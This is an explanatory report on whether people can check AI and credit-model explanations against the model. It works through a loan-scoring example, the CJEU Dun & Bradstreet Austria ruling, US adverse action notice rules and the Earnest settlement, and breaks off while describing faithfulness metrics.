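# AI explanations that users cannot check against the model: ethics, regulation and liability

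## What it means to check an explanation

Banks, employers, hospitals and public bodies use statistical models to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Many also give reasons for the result. A bank sends a letter explaining its refusal, and a chatbot generates a justification for its advice when asked. In this report, an explanation is a statement to a person, the recipient, of why a model gave a particular output. Checking an explanation means comparing what it claims with how the model behaves. Explanations may be wrong, and most recipients cannot check them. This difficulty arises even with a model small enough to work through by hand.

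### One refusal, two letters

Suppose a lender asks each applicant for four facts: annual income, percentage of their credit limit in use, payments missed in the past two years, and years in their current job. The model turns the first three into points and gives the fourth no weight. The lender approves any application that scores 20 or more. One applicant scores as follows.

| Input | Her value | Points per unit | Her points |
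|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£1,000s) | 40 | +2 | +80 |
| Credit limit in use (%) | 90 | −1 | −90 |
| Missed payments | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| Years in current job | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **−10** |

She is 30 points short, so the lender turns her down. It might send her one of two letters. In the credit-use letter, the lender tells her that it refused the loan because she is using 90% of her credit limit, and that it would have approved her at 60%. In the job letter, it tells her that it refused the loan because she has been in her job for only a year, and that it would have approved her after three. The credit-use letter is true, because at 60% her score would be 80 − 60 = 20, which is a pass. The job letter is false, because staying in her job longer would not raise her score.

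She cannot tell which letter to believe. Each contains a fact about her that she knows is correct, and each gives a reason borrowers expect lenders to care about. The job letter may convince her more, since she has just changed employer and half expected that to cause trouble.

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces the recipient and faithful if it is accurate about what made the model give this output. The credit-use letter is both, while the job letter is only plausible. The distinction is older than *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), but the paper explains why it matters. It argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

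An explanation can also help people do their work without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that classifies texts and highlights the words supposedly behind each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better as a result, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model classifies texts. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a defendant's risk score and takes it for the model's reasoning.

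They also don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and leaves things out. For example, the credit-use letter leaves out income, although another £15,000 a year would also have got her the loan. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

### Kinds of explanation

Both letters give a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form as a way to give people reasons without disclosing the model's workings. In its example, an applicant who earns £30,000 does not get a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The paper's definition holds every other input constant, and the ideal explanation names the smallest change that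 would have changed the output.

In the loan model, several changes could count as the smallest. The applicant could cut her credit use by 30 percentage points, earn £15,000 more, or earn £10,000 more and cut her credit use by 10 points. Which is smallest depends on how many pounds count as equal to one percentage point, and the model does not specify this. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) stresses how much discretion this gives the lender, which can choose among several true letters and may choose the one that suits its own interests.

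A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output, measured against a point of comparison. Suppose the comparison is a typical successful borrower who earns £45,000, uses 40% of the credit limit, has missed no payments and scores 50. The applicant scores 60 points lower, 50 because of credit use and 10 because of income. Compared with someone who only just passed, earning £50,000 and using 80% of the limit, she scores 30 points lower, 20 because of income and 10 because of credit use. The main reason changes from credit use to income, though the model and the applicant are the same.

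Both attributions are faithful as long as the lender states the comparison, and neither puts any blame on her year in the job. Without the comparison, "the main reason was your credit use" is too vague to check. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace much of the disagreement between formal measures of faithfulness to gaps like this, where the form of an explanation does not determine what it claims.

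All of these figures come straight from the points table, because the loan model is simple enough to read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would like to see more models like it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, and she reports never having found a high-stakes application that needed a model nobody could read. Others see a trade-off between accuracy and readability, according to *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) for the US standards institute NIST. Readability also doesn't help someone who never sees the model. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to follow or if its owner keeps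 it secret, so the points table is a black box to the applicant because it is kept secret.

For models that nobody can interpret directly, organisations use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Some methods change the inputs and record how the output changes. Others fit a simpler model to the original model's decisions and take the reasons from the simpler model. Post-hoc methods can produce both attributions and counterfactuals.

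A lender's letter can give an applicant's short time in her job as the reason for a refusal when the model relied on something else, even if nobody lied. Suppose the reason comes from a stand-in, a second model fitted to the first model's past decisions, and most applicants with new jobs also use their credit cards heavily. The stand-in could then match most of those decisions by looking only at years in the job, and it would give the job as the reason. Rudin gives a more serious example, in which a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A stand-in that uses race could match the model's predictions closely, and the defendant would read that the model rated him a risk because he is black, although the model did not use race. A high rate of agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that they base their predictions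 on the same factors. Rudin adds that a stand-in that agrees with the model 90% of the time still gets the model's output wrong in one case in ten.

A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it answered as it did. If the lender used a language model to assess the application and then asked it for its reasons, the resulting letter would be a self-explanation. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) consider such accounts highly plausible but question their faithfulness. They argue that the model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer, and that its training favours coherent and helpful text. Short employment is a familiar reason for refusing credit, so a language model might well give that reason in its letter whatever had driven its decision.

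### What faithfulness does not settle

An explanation can be faithful when the data are wrong. Suppose the credit bureau recorded the applicant's limit incorrectly and she really uses 30% of it. Her score should have been 50, well above the pass mark. The credit-use letter is still faithful, because the model received the figure 90. It is also useful, because she can see that the figure is wrong. The job letter would lead her to check an employment record that has no mistake. Such input errors need not be rare. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest, takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error.

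The decision may also be bad. Perhaps the applicant had put a single large purchase on her card and was about to pay it off, and she would have repaid the loan without difficulty. For this reason, Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A faithful letter accurately describes how the model reached a poor result, which at least lets someone object to the reasoning.

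Checking an explanation also means asking whether the recipient understands it. The points table is a complete and accurate explanation, but many borrowers could not use it. A one-line letter is easier to follow but leaves more out. Phillips and colleagues treat intelligibility as a separate requirement and accept that it will sometimes conflict with accuracy.

Even a faithful explanation that the recipient understands can be poor advice. Barocas and colleagues describe a lending model that uses both income and length of employment. An applicant learns that a higher income would have secured the loan and moves to a better-paid job. The move resets the length of employment, and the lender refuses again. The explanation was accurate, but it assumed that nothing else would change when the applicant's income rose.

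### Who is in a position to check

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines a claim about a model as verifiable if there is a method, acceptable to the intended audience, for finding out whether the claim accurately describes the model's behaviour. The available methods depend largely on access to the model.

The organisation that holds the model has the most means of checking an explanation. Someone at the lender can look up the weight on years in the job, see that it is zero, and disregard the job letter. Holding the model helps less when it is a large neural network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. The holder can still rerun the case with any input changed, as often as it likes.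 It can also consult the training data, the documentation and its own past evaluations, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) groups under "outside-the-box" access, as distinct from "white-box" access to the model's internal workings.

An outsider who can only send queries and see the outputs has "black-box" access, which is enough to check these two letters. The outsider submits the applicant's details with three years in the job instead of one and gets another refusal, which shows that the job letter is false. A second query, with credit use at 60%, returns an approval, which supports the credit-use letter. If the lender also returned scores, and the outsider knew that the model simply adds up points, five well-chosen queries would recover all four weights.

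*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, and observes that it suits AI systems well because an auditor can query a model repeatedly and see how it would behave in practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* finds it very limiting. The lender example shows one limit. If the lender had written only "length of employment", with no figure, a single refusal at three years would prove little. The outsider would have to try many lengths, combined with many values of the other inputs, before concluding that length of employment never matters.

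The recipient has one decision and one explanation. If the applicant assumes that the model adds up weighted inputs, with unknown weights *w* and an unknown pass mark *t*, then her refusal tells her this much:

40*w*(income) + 90*w*(credit use) + 0*w*(missed payments) + 1*w*(years in job) < *t*

That is one inequality with five unknowns, and the weight on missed payments drops out because she has missed none. Infinitely many sets of weights satisfy it. The model also might not be a weighted sum. Here are four rules that would all have turned her down.

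| Rule the lender might be using | Her application | Same, at 60% credit use | Same, after three years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The points table | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Approve anyone with three years in the job | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Approve anyone earning £50,000 or more | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Approve anyone at or below 60% credit use, or with three years in the job | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

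The applicant sees only the "Her application" column, where all four rules agree. An outsider who can query the model can fill in the other columns and tell the rules apart. Her credit-use letter would narrow the possibilities if she could rely on it, because it amounts to a second inequality, with 60 in place of 90 and the total at or above *t*. But she can't assume the letter is reliable, because that is what she is trying to check.

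She would still notice a false statement about herself, such as a claim that she missed a payment she had made. She could also take the letter's advice and apply again. With the job letter, she would have to wait two years, and by then the lender may have replaced the model, in which case a second refusal would prove nothing about the old one. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes an applicant in the same position, who was told about her short credit history and high debts. That applicant understands the decision but cannot verify the assessment of her data, test whether a change would alter the outcome, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

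### The parties, and two questions

The lender in this example built the model, ran it and wrote the letter, but these tasks are often split between organisations. The developer is the organisation that builds the model, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make or support decisions, as when a bank buys a scoring model from a software company. The regulator is the public authority that supervises them. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists more roles, including auditors, evaluators and data providers. It also distinguishes the user of a system from its subject. Either can be the recipient of an explanation. In lending, the subject is the applicant who opens the letter, and the user could be a loan officer who sees a score and a list of reasons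 on a screen and then decides.

Who can check an explanation depends on how the work is divided between companies. A bank that rents a model may only be able to send it queries, in which case it can check no more than an outsider could, even though it signs the letter giving the reasons. If the bank also buys the software that writes those reasons, it may be passing on explanations that none of its staff can verify.

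This raises the questions of whether regulators and deployers should require explanations to be checked against the model's behaviour, and who is responsible when a misleading explanation causes harm. In the loan example, a single query, at almost no cost to the bank, would have shown that the explanation about the job letter was misleading, and the applicant who believed it lost two years. Other cases are less clear-cut, because the model may be far harder to test, the party able to test it may have no duty to the recipient, and the harm from a false explanation may range from a moment's confusion to the wrong medical treatment.

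## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: an explanation that contradicted the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to reasons for some automated decisions about them. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article gives the person a way to check whether that information is true. A dispute over an Austrian phone contract brought this problem to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets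 EU law for national courts.

### A very good score and a refusal

A customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by a credit-scoring firm, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to tell her about the logic behind the assessment (CJEU, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025).

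D&B challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing. If the operator had used that score, its refusal to give her a contract for €10 a month was hard to explain.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that D&B had not explained enough for CK to understand her score. The ruling became final, but D&B sent her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused because it thought D&B had already complied. CK then took the council to the city's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), which considered it highly likely that D&B's account was false.

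D&B may have sent the operator a different score from the one it showed CK, or described the weighting wrongly, or the operator may have required an unusually high score. CK could not tell which of these explained the contradiction. She knew something was wrong only because she could compare the score with the refusal. If D&B had shown her a poor score and the same explanation about equal weighting, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

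### What CK needed in order to verify the account

The Vienna court had to specify exactly what D&B must hand over, so it appointed a university professor as an expert. The expert first listed what CK needed in order to follow the calculation:

- the data about her that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the number that the firm had assigned to her for each factor
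- the ranges within which different data would have received the same number.

With these she could redo the sum and see, for example, at what age her number would have changed. But a firm can write a false formula that gives the right total for one person. Suppose a firm tells a customer that her score is the average of a number for age and a number for address, when it actually counts address three times as heavily as age. If she scores 4 on both, the false formula gives the correct result for her, and only other people's scores reveal that it is false.

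| Person | Number for age | Number for address | Score by the stated formula | Score the firm issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Comparison A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Comparison B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Comparison C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The expert therefore also wanted comparison cases. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, D&B was to list the scores it had issued under the same calculation rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's. The list had to contain at least 100 cases, each documented as fully as CK's. Alternatively, the court could choose a smaller number, but at least 25, for full documentation. D&B would have to justify every score that departed from its stated formula. It would also have to say who had commissioned each score and who had received it, so that someone could confirm the cases were genuine. If doubts remained, an expert would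 get access to the systems that had calculated the scores.

This check uses past outputs, whereas an outside auditor would send new queries. It also exposes other people's data, because the comparison cases could not be anonymous, and a formula that D&B regarded as secret. The Vienna court suggested that the firm might show this material only to a court or public authority, which would then verify D&B's explanation.

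The referring court asked the CJEU whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can verify that the decision was really based on it. The referring court thought so, warning that without verification the right of access would be empty, because any company could lawfully give false information. This slightly overstates the problem, since a company can have a duty to tell the truth even if nobody can detect a lie. But a company has less reason to get its explanation right if it expects nobody to check.

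### When a score counts as a decision

The CJEU paused the case to decide C-634/21 first, which concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA. In both cases, the credit bureau sold a score and another company decided whether to refuse the customer. If only that other company counted as having made a decision, CK would have had to ask the phone operator to explain a formula that D&B was keeping secret.

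According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the CJEU ruled in December 2023 that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. This puts the duty to explain on the organisation that holds the model, which is best able to check the explanation. In CK's case that was D&B, the developer, rather than the operator that deployed the score.

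The person still has to show that the score led to a decision, and courts have disagreed about how. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth made this easier for the person. It presumed that a company that pays for a score relies heavily on it, unless someone proves otherwise.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), was stricter. A mail-order company had looked up a customer's score, and its system could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if the score was poor. The data protection authority ordered the credit bureau to explain its logic, and a lower court dismissed the bureau's appeal, reasoning that companies buy such scores and give them decisive weight. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had never established that anyone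 made a particular decision about this customer. Under the Austrian approach, someone who only suspects that a score counted against them may get no explanation.

### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in CK's case that there is a "genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and why it produced this result. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly use their right to contest automated decisions if they do not understand the reasons for them.

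The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, in the sense used here. A merely plausible account is not enough, nor is a general description of how credit scoring works. The Court added that a complicated calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it.

The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand, so the Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The expert had asked for the formula largely to test it, but the Court considered it as a way of informing CK and found it unsuitable. The judgment does not stop a company from supplying the formula along with a plain explanation, but it does not give the recipient a right to the formula.

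The Court said that the Vienna court could instead accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), presents this as one way of making the decision intelligible. Such an explanation can be clear and faithful, but CK could not rerun her assessment with a different address to check whether it was true, and D&B could choose which of several true counterfactuals to give her.

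The Vienna court had asked directly whether the recipient must be able to verify the explanation. The CJEU answered this together with two other questions by describing what the company must explain, but it never said yes or no. Where it discussed verification, it addressed whether people can verify "the accuracy of the personal data" and pointed to the general right to see one's own data.

The right to inspect data would expose a wrongly recorded credit limit, but not the false job letter in the loan example, because the applicant really had been in her job for only a year.

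The Court dealt separately with the contradiction in CK's case. If D&B had failed to give her the profile on which the operator relied, she could use her right of access to obtain it. If the real result differed from the one D&B had disclosed, D&B would have to explain the difference and describe how it had reached the real result. These remedies are useful to someone who has already noticed a contradiction, and they depend on a second account from the firm whose first account is in doubt.

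D&B could not refuse disclosure outright by claiming trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers the information secret, or finds other people's data in it, must give it to the data protection authority or a court. That body must then "balance the rights and interests at issue" and decide how much the person may see. The Vienna court had proposed that the same body also check whether the company's account was accurate, but the CJEU's answer covers only the balancing.

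### Can anyone test whether the explanation is true?

On one reading, the Court requires a true explanation but gives the recipient no general means of verifying it, and the authority that sees the secret material must weigh interests rather than test whether the explanation is true. The judgment largely supports this reading. The Court had the expert's proposal for comparison cases before it and neither adopted nor rejected it. A further difficulty arises if a firm refuses to produce such cases, because its duty to hand over protected material applies to information that it owes the recipient, and the Court never said that CK was owed other people's scores.

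But the judgment leaves more room for checking than this reading suggests. A national court may order a company to disclose protected material to the other side, in full or in part, if the other side needs it for an effective legal remedy. The Vienna court could use this power to try to obtain some of what its expert wanted. Data protection authorities have a separate power under the GDPR to obtain all the information they need for their work. An authority that already has the formula, because it must decide whether to keep it secret, could compare it with the company's explanation. If the two did not match, the company would not have explained the procedure it "actually applied", and would be in breach. So the law allows an authority to check an explanation, but the judgment does not oblige it to.

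Commentators have stressed different parts of the ruling. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* describes a "comprehensive" right to information. A Swiss banking-law commentary, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, says that the company must explain its algorithm but need not disclose it. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* emphasises that companies must submit their trade secrets to a court or authority for assessment. Langenbucher and Bauer accept that the ruling strengthens consumers' rights but question whether it improves transparency.

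The favourable readings are right that companies now owe much more than a score and a vague sentence, but a right to more information does not entitle people to evidence that the information is correct. CK had received a specific claim, that D&B weighted her data equally, and a longer explanation could have contained more claims like it.

Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services that it expected explanations to meet a high standard. Each explanation had to deal with the person's own case, and a general description of scoring would probably not be enough. Companies that withheld information as a trade secret might have to send it to the authority, which would weigh the competing interests. The authority warned that it could fine companies that failed to give people the required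 information or to cooperate with it. It did not tell companies to test their explanations against their models, or say that it would test them itself.

### What happened afterwards

The CJEU does not decide the underlying dispute, so CK's case went back to the Vienna court. That court does not appear to have published a further decision, and it is unclear whether CK ever learned why the operator turned her down.

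A similar case did reach a result. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that in May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against a credit agency, which the article does not name. The agency is apparently Dun & Bradstreet Austria, since both went through a merger on 29 September 2021. It had denied making automated decisions and claimed to hold no specific scores for the complainant. The court proceedings revealed that it had supplied scores to other companies in 2016 and 2018, which indicated "very good creditworthiness".

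The agency again relied on trade secrets. The court rejected the argument because the agency had not shown which information was secret and, despite repeated requests, had not submitted it for the balancing that the CJEU requires. The court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. The case shows that a court can uncover a false statement that the person affected could not have disproved alone, but it took almost six and a half years from the original complaint. The statement also concerned whether the scores existed, which is much easier to establish than whether a firm has described its formula correctly.

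Other regulators have acted against companies that explained too little. The privacy campaign group noyb (2025) reported that the Austrian authority had found an automated credit rating by the agency KSV1870 unlawful after the rating prevented someone from getting an energy contract. The authority reprimanded both the agency that developed the rating and the energy supplier that deployed it for their lack of transparency, and told both to provide a comprehensible explanation. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give meaningful information about automated refusals of credit cards, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

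The largest case concerns work rather than credit. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over software that deactivated drivers' accounts. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber's systems could flag and suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. A missing or misleading reason could cost these drivers their income, whereas CK had lost a €10 phone contract.

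The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber partly over what it told drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two legal grounds. One is Article 22, because Uber let software make serious decisions without the required human review. The other is Article 13, which requires a company that collects people's data to tell them about automated decisions and the logic behind them. The CJEU treats that duty and the right to ask for an explanation under Article 15 as parts of a whole.

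In Xinhua's account, however, the regulator accused Uber of failing to inform drivers properly and deactivating them without warning, not of giving them false reasons. A regulator can establish that information is missing by reading what the company sent, but to show that a reason is false, it would also have to find out what the software did. Uber has appealed against the fine (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

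## US credit denials: the duty to give accurate reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant its reasons or explain how to get them, whereas CK had to ask for an explanation and then go to court over it. Congress created this duty in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Lawyers call the statement of reasons an adverse action notice. Unlike the applicant, the lender that writes the notice can at least query the model.

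### What a notice must contain

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which implements ECOA. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation since 2011, publishes official comments on how to apply it.

A notice must give the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. In its comments, the CFPB doesn't set a number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

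If the lender uses a scoring system, the notice may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every one that was a principal reason. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The comments give the age of the applicant's car as an example. US law therefore requires a faithful explanation, even if a less faithful one would be more plausible. The job letter in the loan example would break the rule because the model gave no weight to years in the job.

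The comments are less strict about detail. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it could write "proportion of credit limit in use" without mentioning that 60% would have secured the loan. Such a notice is accurate, but it is vaguer and harder to test than the credit-use letter, and it gives the applicant less to act on.

Lenders also can't satisfy ECOA by listing the factors behind an applicant's credit score. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused the loan for some other reason.

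Congress had two main purposes in requiring notices, and a false reason defeats both. It expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain themselves. A lender that refuses someone because of her race must either admit it or invent another reason, so the deterrent depends on some risk that the false reason will be discovered. Congress also wanted to educate applicants, who could then improve their credit or correct a mistake in the lender's information.

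### The 2022 circular and its withdrawal

Regulation B predates machine learning in lending, and some lenders wondered how it applied to models they could not interpret. The CFPB answered in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology it uses, and may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from doing so. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is not a defense.

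In the circular's first endnote, the agency noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which might not be possible with less interpretable models. A lender that took its reasons from a stand-in model would therefore have needed a way to compare them with the model that made the decision. The endnote did not impose a full duty to check, since it did not prescribe a test, set a standard of accuracy or tell lenders to validate every notice.

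The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this was part of a wider withdrawal of guidance that included a 2023 circular on the same subject.

In April 2026 the CFPB amended the regulation itself in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The amendments took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. They abolished the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no adequate business justification. They also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted the special credit programmes that for-profit lenders may offer to disadvantaged groups.

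Lenders must still give accurate reasons after both changes. The 2026 rule leaves the section on notices and its comments unchanged, and keeps an existing comment that lenders must also notify anyone they turn away from a special credit programme. The basic duty to give specific reasons is in ECOA, which only Congress can amend. The agency withdrew its explicit statement about validation along with the circular, but a lender that sends the wrong reasons still breaks the regulation.

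Accurate reasons may now matter more for detecting discrimination. Under the effects test, a pattern in a lender's approvals could have supported a claim without evidence of the lender's intent. The amended rule still prohibits treating people differently because of race or sex, including through neutral-looking criteria that a lender deliberately uses as stand-ins for them. Someone who suspects this needs to know which criteria the lender used.

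Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued on 29 October 2026 to restore the protections in place before the amendments. This was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. It challenges the three amendments and does not concern notices. The rule does not change state anti-discrimination law, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out, and states can enforce their own laws against lenders whose notices are wrong.

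### Earnest and the drop-down menu

On 10 July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew the circular, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Much of the case concerned discrimination, but the state also alleged that Earnest had sent applicants inaccurate reasons, in breach of ECOA, Regulation B and the state's consumer protection law. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

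The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement agreement from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, gives the state's account of how the reasons came to be inaccurate. When Earnest's staff refused a loan manually, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational variables that the company's models scored. Those variables included the rank of the applicant's school, the type of degree and the "Cohort Default Rate", the average loan default rate associated with a particular college. If the real reason was missing from the menu, the employee picked another.

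Under Regulation B, a lender that uses a standard form may not tick the closest reason on the list if it is not the real one. The appendix to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives the example of a lender that considers references only from banks. The lender should write "insufficient bank references", because an applicant told "insufficient credit references" might get a reference from a finance company, which the lender would ignore.

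The missing menu entries could also have hidden possible discrimination. Earnest used the Cohort Default Rate in its refinancing model until September 2017, and Massachusetts alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An applicant given some other reason from the menu would not have known to ask why her college's default rate had counted against her.

Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically, but the state alleged that this sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out the reason "without insight as to why the model declined the application". The employee's post-hoc explanation was therefore a guess, but it could easily be plausible, since someone who handles loan applications all day knows the usual reasons for refusal.

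These failures can happen even with a simple model. Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. Using a readable model, as Rudin advises, would not have prevented a false notice if the employee writing it could not select the variable that mattered.

Most of the testing the settlement requires is for discrimination, such as annual tests of the models and of the rules that automatically refuse applicants. But one paragraph requires Earnest to test the reasons it gives for refusals. The company's written policies must include methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and that its notices give the specific and accurate principal reasons. They must also include methods to confirm the accuracy of every system that produces reasons for refusal, and to make it possible to validate "the accuracy of each reason on every individual Adverse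 Action Notice".

This goes further than the circular's endnote, which concerned only post-hoc approximations. A drop-down menu is also a system for producing reasons, so Earnest must be able to validate the reasons its staff select. But the settlement does not define accuracy, specify a test or require an outside reviewer, and it does not clearly oblige Earnest to validate each notice before sending it. Earnest must review its own compliance, correct any failures and report to the Attorney General, then report annually for three more years. The Attorney General's Office may also ask for the underlying data on Massachusetts customers.

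The record-keeping terms may be as useful as the paragraph on validation. Earnest must keep the inputs and the model's prediction for each application, and an inventory of each model's parameters and the dates it was in use. With these records, the company could rerun an old application through the model used to decide it, change one input and test whether the stated reason was accurate.

The settlement does not require Earnest to send corrected notices to people who may already have received false reasons. The $2.5 million goes to the state, and the Attorney General may use some of it to compensate consumers but does not have to.

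### Three ways to measure faithfulness

The settlement doesn't specify a validation method, so Earnest has to choose one. The simplest is to replace the applicant's value for the factor named in the notice with an approved applicant's value and measure how much the score changes. Researchers have developed several formal measures from this idea, and Shanklin and colleagues compare three of them.

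Let *x* be the refused application and *s*(*x*) the model's score in favour of refusing it. Infidelity applies to an explanation that gives each input a number. The tester changes some inputs, adds up the numbers to predict how far the score should fall, and compares the prediction with what happens:

infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

A lower result is better. The other two measures apply to a list of reasons, *R*, such as the reasons in an adverse action notice:

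sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only the inputs in *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with the inputs in *R* removed)

Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the stated reasons are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when the stated reasons are removed, so higher is better. Researchers designed both measures for text, where a tester can delete words. A lender can't delete an applicant's income, so it would substitute the income of a reference applicant.

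In the loan example, the applicant scored 60 points below a typical successful borrower, 50 because of credit use and 10 because of income. In the table, each letter counts as attributing all 60 points to the factor it names, and infidelity is calculated by replacing each of the four inputs in turn.

| Letter | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
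|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Years in job | 1,550 | 60 | 0 |

The credit-use letter does far better on all three measures. However, the loan model only adds up points, while in many machine-learning models the effect of one input depends on the others.

Shanklin and colleagues construct an example where this matters. A model uses four inputs, here called A, B, C and D, and gives an application a score of 20. Replacing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Three explanations assign different numbers to the inputs, and each lists the two inputs with the highest numbers as its reasons.

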